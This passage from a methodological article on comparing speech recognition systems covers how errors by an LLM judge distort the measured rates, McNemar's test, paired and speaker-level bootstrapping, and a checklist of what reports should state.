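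The slot scores rely on reference details that a program extracted, rather than details a person labelled. They measure whether the same program extracts the same details from the corrected transcript, so an error that doesn't affect the program's output doesn't affect the score, even if it might matter to a listener. Evaluators should choose the main measure before they see the results, based on what the transcripts are for, and report the others beside it.

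### Keeping an LLM judge fixed

An LLM judge adds variation that WER doesn't have. Its verdicts depend on the prompt, the model version and sometimes chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges repeatedly and found that their verdicts varied between runs.

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a share f of sentences, whether the transcript is good or bad. If the true share of failed sentences is e, the judge will report

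e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f

If an ASR system's true failure rate is 10%, the measured rate is 11.6% with a judge that errs 2% of the time and 14% with one that errs 5% of the time. Switching from the first judge to the second would make the same system look 2.4 points worse. Judge errors also shrink real differences, so two systems with true failure rates of 10% and 12% would appear 1.8 points apart under the second judge instead of 2.

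Scores also depend on the rule for combining verdicts. A stricter voting rule probably explains part of the gap between the starting scores in the two S²ER papers.

Evaluators can hold most of these choices constant. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model that anyone can download and keep, as their judge for S²ER. The Answer Error Rate depends on three commercial models, which their owners can change or withdraw. Wang and colleagues also fixed the prompt, the random seed and the exact model files for their agent, and set the temperature to 0. They still ran 50 requests three times to check for remaining variation.

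A report should include the judge's full prompt, model version and settings, the order in which the judge saw the two texts, and the rule for combining verdicts. If the judge has to change, evaluators should rescore the old transcripts with the new judge before they compare systems.

### A gap of ten requests out of 594

Even with identical procedures, a small gap may be luck. In Wang and colleagues' test of tool calls, the agent got 445 of 594 requests right with Whisper's transcripts and 435 with SenseVoice's, or 74.9% and 73.2%. If the two systems had handled separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference would be

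√(0.749 × 0.251 / 594 + 0.732 × 0.268 / 594) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The gap of 1.7 points is about two-thirds of one standard error, so it would be weak evidence that Whisper is better.

But both systems handled the same requests, so McNemar's test can compare them on only the requests where their outcomes differed. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the two systems are equally good. A net gap of ten can come from very different splits:

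| Right only with Whisper | Right only with SenseVoice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 35 | 25 | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues give only the totals, so readers can't tell which row is closest. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the two systems had different outcomes on 20 requests or fewer. In that case, at least 144 of the 149 requests that failed with Whisper would also have failed with SenseVoice. This is possible but unlikely, because the two systems make different transcription errors.

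Lebryk and colleagues altered Cohere's model internally to suppress its familiarity with the test set, then gave it 157 clips with silenced numbers. The altered model failed to recover ten numbers that the original had recovered, and recovered two that the original had missed (p = 0.039). The net change of eight is smaller than Whisper's lead of ten, but the evidence is clearer because only two clips changed in the other direction.

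McNemar's test needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. For WER, researchers can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some utterances will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both systems' WER on that sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

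Testing both systems on the same utterances cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero, the data don't show which system is better.

Both methods assume that the utterances are independent, which is wrong if one person speaks many of them. A system that struggles with a speaker's accent may fail on all of that person's sentences. With m sentences per speaker and a correlation of r between sentences from the same speaker, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

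1 + (m − 1)r

With 600 sentences from 30 speakers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test is only as informative as about 207 independent sentences. The bootstrap should then draw whole speakers instead of single sentences. It should also keep together sentences from one conversation, or recordings of several synthetic voices reading one text. Similarly, Wang and colleagues draw whole source requests, each with all its edited versions. Lu and colleagues' 1,647 comparisons of SITAR scores come from only 30 passages, so their results are less certain than 1,647 independent comparisons would be.

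Testing many pairs of systems also makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues use the Holm correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. Three ASR systems make three pairs, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. None of these methods can correct for differences in text clean-up or references, which affect every sample in the same way.

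### What a comparable report must state

- The version of the test set, the list of utterances, and whether the references are word for word, tidied or corrected
- The exact ASR model, its language setting and any prompt
- The clean-up program and its version, and how it treats numbers and runaway output
- Whether the WER pools all words or averages sentences, and how the report weights the test sets
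- The transcripts and the results for each utterance, with every measure computed on the same transcripts
- For answers and tasks, the language model and its text baseline
- For LLM judges, the model version, full prompt, settings and voting rule
- The confidence interval for the difference between systems, and whether the bootstrap drew sentences, speakers or conversations
- Whether the test set was public before the model was trained, and the model's score on private or newer recordings
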